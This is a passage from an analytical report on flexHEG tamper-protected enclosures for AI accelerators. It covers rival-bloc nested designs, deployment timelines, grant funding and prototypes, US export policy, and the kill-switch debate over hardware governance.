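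Spare capacity works better in an NVL72 than in the grids Google uses to connect its TPUs. When an NVL72 accelerator fails, the others can still reach one another through the switches. In a grid, chips pass data through their neighbors, so the network must route around a failed chip. The training software must also tolerate failures, because a conventional training job stops when any one accelerator fails. Salpekar and colleagues describe a method that lets the rest of the cluster continue while a group containing a failed GPU restarts.

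Some failed devices will still have to leave the data center. Aarne and Petrie want owners to dispose of them verifiably, such as by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction. This is simple for an enclosed board but expensive for a sealed rack in which only one chip has failed. Rack operators would probably need a supervised procedure for opening the enclosures, which would give up some of the simplicity that makes large enclosures attractive.

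### Layers, and chips that never reach an enclosure

Designers could also put a chip-scale enclosure inside a larger one. Petrie and Aarne think that tampering with logic on the chip would probably take advanced equipment, and an outer enclosure would make it harder to bring that equipment close enough. The inner enclosure would protect the chip while a technician had the outer one open. But chip-scale protection requires the manufacturer's help and cannot be added to existing accelerators.

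Another advantage of an inner layer is that it is in place early. An accelerator has no protection until someone fits its enclosure, and anyone who diverts it before then gets an unrestricted chip. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues call this a major potential downside of putting the guarantee processor on a separate chip. This unprotected period is likely to be longer for larger enclosures, because a rack enclosure can't be closed until every tray is installed, which may happen in the owner's building.

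One remedy is to pair the accelerator cryptographically with a particular guarantee processor, so that the accelerator cannot run without it. Another is to build both into the same piece of silicon, which would make it harder to divert accelerators before they have a guarantee processor. Neither ensures that the chip is in an enclosure unless the guarantee processor is also designed not to start until it detects an intact one.

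Aarne and Petrie therefore want an international body, its member states or both to oversee production. Inspectors and cameras would watch the factories, and components would travel between them in tamper-evident packaging. Each customer would receive randomly selected devices, so that someone who had compromised a batch couldn't arrange to buy it. For chips already in use, they propose taking a census and then recalling some fraction for retrofitting. They concede that governments might pressure companies to falsify records, and that perfect coverage would be very hard to reach. Still, they expect that the amount of unaccounted computing power could become comparable to that from other marginal sources, such as consumer graphics cards.

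### Enclosures built by rivals

Layers could also help states that do not trust each other's engineering. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each device two guarantee processors, one from each of two rival blocs, and locking the device if their outputs disagree. The mechanism that compares the outputs would need an enclosure that both blocs trust, so each bloc could build one, with one inside the other. An attacker would have to get through both, and countries outside the blocs could trust the device as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding.

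Nesting would worsen several of the problems above. Heat would have to cross two walls, either layer could raise a false alarm, and a repair might need both blocs' permission. Aarne and Petrie discuss the added cost but not these effects, which could matter more for a 1,200-watt chip.

Aarne and Petrie's alternative needs an enclosure with only one wall. Each bloc would build the enclosures for the other's accelerators, so each would have a reason to make them hard for the other to defeat. A builder might leave itself a hidden way in, but Aarne and Petrie think that denying the builder access to the finished devices would remove much of that danger. This seems more convincing for enclosures that only record tampering or erase keys. If the enclosure can destroy the accelerator, a rival could hide a timer in it that would work without any further access. Aarne and Petrie advise against using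 the same arrangement for guarantee processors, because a deliberate flaw in one could let a bloc restrict the other's chips.

Aarne and Petrie see a jointly designed enclosure as the possible long-term answer for high-stakes agreements. Commercial designs typically assume weaker attackers, and manufacturers in a hurry to release new chips compromise on security testing. Buyers also have difficulty judging how secure the products are. Publishing a finished design would not end all suspicion, because a subtle weakness can be hard to find afterwards. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency planted such weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They expect an international body to adopt a stopgap standard based on existing technology until a joint design is ready.

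## Timelines, funding and reception

Such a stopgap would have to last until someone builds a better enclosure. The flexHEG documents contain five relevant figures, most of them between one and four years. Two are goals for when the hardware should exist, and three are estimates of how long particular work would take.

| Figure | What it measures | Start of the clock | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|---|
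| 2–4 years, ideally sooner | Goal in the interim report: manufacture at scale | August 2024 | 2026–2028 |
| 2027 | Goal in Part II: large-scale deployment | None | 2027 |
| 1–3 years | Estimate in Part II: a tamper-evident enclosure for accelerators already in use | Start of the project | 2026–2028 |
| 2–4 years | Estimate in Part II: a full flexHEG system, if integration is easy | Start of the project | 2027–2029 |
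| 3.7–7.9 years | Estimate in Part II: accelerators with built-in flexHEG hardware displace older ones in frontier AI development | Manufacturer begins active work | End of 2028 to early 2033 |

The dates in the last three rows assume that work began in April 2025, the date on the reports. That assumption is optimistic, because Petrie and Aarne were only proposing the work. They chose 2027 because companies planned to build enormous data centers between 2025 and 2030, and AI developers may keep using that hardware well after 2030. Protection that arrived after 2027 would miss many important chips.

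### Why built-in protection would take so long

The estimate of 3.7–7.9 years has two parts. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that adding flexHEG to all the leading accelerator designs would take 1–4 years. Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules, but some sources put a major architectural change at three years from design to rollout. The new chips must then displace the old ones. Petrie and Aarne cite an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, which suggests that an accelerator generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7–3.9 years after its successor launches. The sum is

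1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years at best, and 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years at worst.

This does not require anyone to scrap the old chips. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. At that pace, the chips in place at the start would make up about a ninth of the total after 2.7 years and a twenty-sixth after 3.9. If growth slows, unprotected chips will stay relevant for longer than estimated.

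On these figures, built-in hardware was very unlikely to meet the 2027 goal, and only retrofitting had a good chance. To displace older chips by the end of 2027, a manufacturer would have had to start by about April 2024, four months before the interim report came out. The goal is somewhat less demanding, requiring only large-scale deployment in new data centers. But a manufacturer that started in April 2025 would still have produced its first protected chips between 2026 and 2029, or in 2028 if a redesign takes three years.

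The estimate of 2–4 years for a full system therefore assumes that engineers can add flexHEG through a firmware update or a retrofit. If they can't, deployment has to wait for chip designers to add it. Petrie and Aarne divide the work into four projects, covering the enclosure, the guarantee processor, reliable records of what the accelerators computed, and automatic checks of those records. They imagine a budget of $10 million to $100 million, and their estimates for the four projects add up to roughly 50–90 person-years, not counting the time to combine the parts.

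The enclosure accounts for only 2–10 of those person-years. This estimate looks low because the project would adapt existing seals, locks and cameras, and would produce a recommended design and evidence that it works, not enclosures installed in data centers. Petrie and Aarne say that advancing the state of the art would take more work, but they do not estimate how much. No published estimate therefore exists for developing a tamper-responsive enclosure that might withstand a hostile state.

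### Starting with locks and cameras

Petrie and Aarne put tamper evidence first partly because the other projects depend on it, directly or through the guarantee processor. They also want results that data centers can use within 1–3 years, which rules out most unproven technology. The team would study how AI data centers currently handle security and repairs, test the most promising seals and cameras in realistic conditions, and ideally have outsiders try to defeat the result.

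The FlexHEG reports give tamper resistance a lower priority on the expectation that companies will develop it anyway to protect model weights. This is plausible, but a company that buys an enclosure to keep thieves out has little reason to pay extra for one that also keeps out the company itself.

In Part I, Petrie and colleagues sketch how a simpler system might lead to custom enclosures. Companies would begin by combining confidential computing with a modified network card, protected by locks, seals, cameras and simple sensors. Use in real data centers would reveal flaws and build some trust. Governments could then require the system for certain purposes, such as running sensitive models abroad, and would examine the supply chain more closely.

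If the major powers later decided to coordinate, they would extend this existing system to the leading AI companies' data centers and then to others. Each side's experts would review the design documents and take apart sample components to check that the two match. Meanwhile, an international body would commission a new design. Custom enclosures without the old flaws would appear only near the end of the scenario, when extremely powerful AI has become commonplace.

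States would therefore start to rely on the system before it had its strongest physical protection. Petrie and colleagues accept this, and expect inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and espionage to compensate for the weaker protection. They call the sequence hypothetical. Its early stages depended heavily on one US policy.

### The loss of the AI Diffusion Framework

That policy was the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of US export controls announced in January 2025. From 2026, the framework would have required approved operators running export-controlled frontier models in a middle tier of countries to protect the weights even from rogue employees with physical access. Petrie and colleagues hoped such rules would create a market for hardware security. They suggested adding tamper responses that would wipe or disable chips if a foreign government seized them.

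In May 2025, the US Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and would not enforce it. The flexHEG reports are dated April but appeared on arXiv in June, so most readers first saw them after the announcement.

Other, weaker sources of demand remain. Petrie and colleagues also propose requiring tamper protection in government procurement and in FedRAMP, the US program that sets security standards for cloud services. A bottleneck is the lack of a standard for tamper protection suitable for AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) analyzes existing security standards as groundwork for minimum verifiability requirements, but concentrates on confidential computing.

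The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Chips can do this without an enclosure, by measuring how long signals take to reach a trusted landmark. An enclosure would make the result more reliable by making the key that identifies the chip harder to extract. A location requirement would therefore encourage the development of enclosures only indirectly.

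### Grants and prototypes

The first hardware effort began alongside the interim report. Petrie and colleagues described a proof of concept that would use off-the-shelf components and cost less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor. It was not meant to meet all the security requirements, and they did not list the ones it would leave out, so the $5,000 figure is not a reliable estimate for a production enclosure. They saw no major reason to expect a high cost per device in production, but said it would depend on the design.

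The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* projected that a consolidated research effort could demonstrate compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. The goal was for every component to reach at least level 7 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from level 1 (basic principles) to level 9 (a system proven in use).

The Survival and Flourishing Fund soon issued a call for proposals, *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). It offered an estimated $1 million to $4 million for projects that would take components from levels 2–4 to levels 6–7 and produce prototypes within 12 months. Because the fund considered the work urgent, it was willing to pay extra for early completion.

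The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $4.1 million in the end. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn provided $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. The largest recommended grant, $1,229,000, was for the company Amodo Design. TamperSec, which specializes in enclosures, was to receive $461,000, or about 11% of the total. Another $778,000 was for a "Security Layers Project" at the company Earendil. The fund described every grant as general support and warned that some might not go through, so the amount spent on enclosures is unclear.

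Grantees had to release their work as open source, but the fund allowed exceptions for components that reveal tampering, because publishing their designs might make them less effective. These exceptions are in tension with the need for rival states to examine the enclosure before they trust it.

There is little public evidence of what the grantees built. In an undated hiring notice on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that TamperSec's product prevents nanometer-scale modifications to AI chips. The notice includes no test results, and the company was looking for an engineer to design tamper-detecting sensor layers, which suggests the product was still in development. A team listed in the PL Network directory is designing open, tamper-proof computing hardware. It says it has demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere, but does not describe how they performed.

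The most concrete test concerns the response to tampering. In *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), an August talk at BSides Las Vegas, a researcher supported by the Survival and Flourishing Fund reported physically destroying the chip of an older Nvidia data center GPU, although some trials left the chip intact. The researcher had not yet connected the mechanism to a tamper-detection system, and left safe containment and certification for later. The talk's claim that the approach is suitable for immediate deployment therefore seems premature.

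None of these accounts describes a test of a complete enclosure around a working accelerator. On the public evidence up to late 2026, prototypes of some kind existed, but nobody had shown that an enclosure could detect intrusion, respond in time and keep a modern AI chip cool. Companies may have unpublished results.

### A larger public program

In a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, Ammann and Dalrymple proposed a more ambitious effort, a three-year program with about $30 million in funding. It would cover the guarantee processor, its link to the accelerator, secure updates and an anti-tamper enclosure. The program could have several teams compete, as in the DARPA model, or be run as a focused research organization, a temporary nonprofit that pursues one technical goal. They warned against scattering the money across unconnected academic grants.

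The FlexHEG reports argue that industry will not build the technology on its own, at least not in time for the next few years of data center construction, because no company combines the necessary skills, resources and incentives. They compare the AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers hesitated because they could not check how far a car had driven. The comparison works for customers who want proof about a model, but less well for the enclosure, which may have to withstand years of government-backed attacks that odometers rarely face.

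The program would aim for readiness levels 5–6, meaning a prototype that works in a relevant environment, and then hand the technology to industry. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had hoped for levels 6–7 within a year. Ammann and Dalrymple therefore asked for about seven times the money and three times the time to reach a lower level. The comparison isn't exact, because they wanted an integrated system and the fund accepted work on single components. Even so, a program starting at the end of 2025 would have finished in late 2028, well after the 2027 goal, without a product ready for manufacture.

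### Too slow, or more than the problem requires

Few people outside the project have commented on the enclosure specifically. Most criticism concerns hardware governance in general, and several of the more detailed assessments come from people close to the proposal. For instance, Petrie co-wrote the 2025 workshop paper by O’Gara and colleagues, and Aarne mentored Ruiloba Portilla's project.

In Part I, Petrie and colleagues expect some readers to find flexHEG excessive for the problems AI currently poses, and others to think the need is so urgent that flexHEG would arrive too late. They allow that one of these groups may be right. They reply to the first group that the system addresses future risks and takes years to build, so waiting for the risks to become obvious would mean starting too late. They reply to the second that partial results would still be useful. For example, a small number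 of trusted devices could support joint tests of AI models, and less secure versions could help with domestic regulation.

This is a good argument for funding research, but a weaker one for relying on flexHEG in a treaty that states may need soon. Petrie and colleagues also concede that simpler methods might make flexHEG unnecessary if the main states trusted each other enough.

Some later proposals are meant to avoid the wait. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, outlines a system that operators could add to existing AI hardware and, in principle, build from off-the-shelf parts. Guards, access controls and inspections would ensure correct wiring and installation, but nobody would need to inspect the silicon in depth. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) considers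 how an operator could prove to an auditor that its cluster ran no undeclared workloads.

Both approaches still depend on physical security. It is a prerequisite for the working paper's design, and the auditor in the fingerprinting proposal must check that the operator could not have tampered with the evidence. The working paper's design is closer to Petrie and Aarne's starting point than to a custom enclosure. It seems quicker to build, but states would have to tolerate a continuing foreign presence or some other form of trusted guarding, which the original flexHEG vision was meant to make unnecessary.

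### Resistance to states and disruption for operators

O'Gara and colleagues consider robust anti-tamper techniques essential, possibly even against states. The enclosure is most open to doubt on this point. The usual reply is that the enclosure only has to make large-scale cheating too expensive, a standard the Survival and Flourishing Fund also adopted. Testing that reply would require estimating the cost of the thousandth successful attack as well as the first.

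Operators worry about cooling and repairs, and the largest cloud companies already use their own hardware to manage and encrypt their networks. Petrie and Aarne think that these companies could replace it with a flexHEG version, but at considerable cost. Installing flexHEG components in major data centers would take substantial cooperation from the operators or the chip designers. Without it, Petrie and Aarne would focus on less intrusive components and accept weaker security and fewer capabilities.

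One of the better arguments for the staged path is that early deployments with simple seals would show, at low risk, how much the seals disrupt maintenance.

### The kill-switch objection

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, opposed building kill switches or backdoors into GPUs. He argued that they would create permanent vulnerabilities for hackers and hostile governments to exploit, and distinguished them from optional features under the user's control, such as remotely wiping a lost phone. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. Reber was writing about hardware controls in general, not enclosures, but an enclosure that can destroy a chip raises the same suspicion.

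Petrie and colleagues partly address this concern by keeping the tamper response self-contained, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But some versions of flexHEG would require accelerators to obtain a new license every few months or stop working. An owner could reasonably call that a kill switch, however well the designers isolate the enclosure's sensors.

To prevent abuse, the interim report proposes that *k* out of *n* parties must approve each update or license. No single state could impose new restrictions, but any *n* − *k* + 1 parties could block a renewal by withholding their signatures. If five of seven states had to sign, for example, three could shut down everyone's chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could fall back on a permanent set of basic rules, such as a limit on the size of clusters, but Petrie and Aarne point out that nobody could fix a security flaw in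 the fallback version without the users' cooperation.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building off-switches directly into chips to guard against theft and diversion and to allow a rapid response if AI becomes more dangerous. Several parties might have to agree before a chip could run. The paper favors dedicated hardware because a sophisticated physical attack might defeat a switch that relies on firmware. Reber would presumably consider a switch worse if it were harder to remove.

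Petrie and colleagues have a stronger reply for devices that only verify. They argue that such devices would give governments no new power to stop anyone's computations, and that determined states can already carry out extensive surveillance. They add that if governments come to consider AI as dangerous as nuclear technology, they will probably impose some oversight anyway, and flexHEG could make it more private and less subject to one state's control. A device that only verifies also would not need an enclosure that can disable the accelerator.
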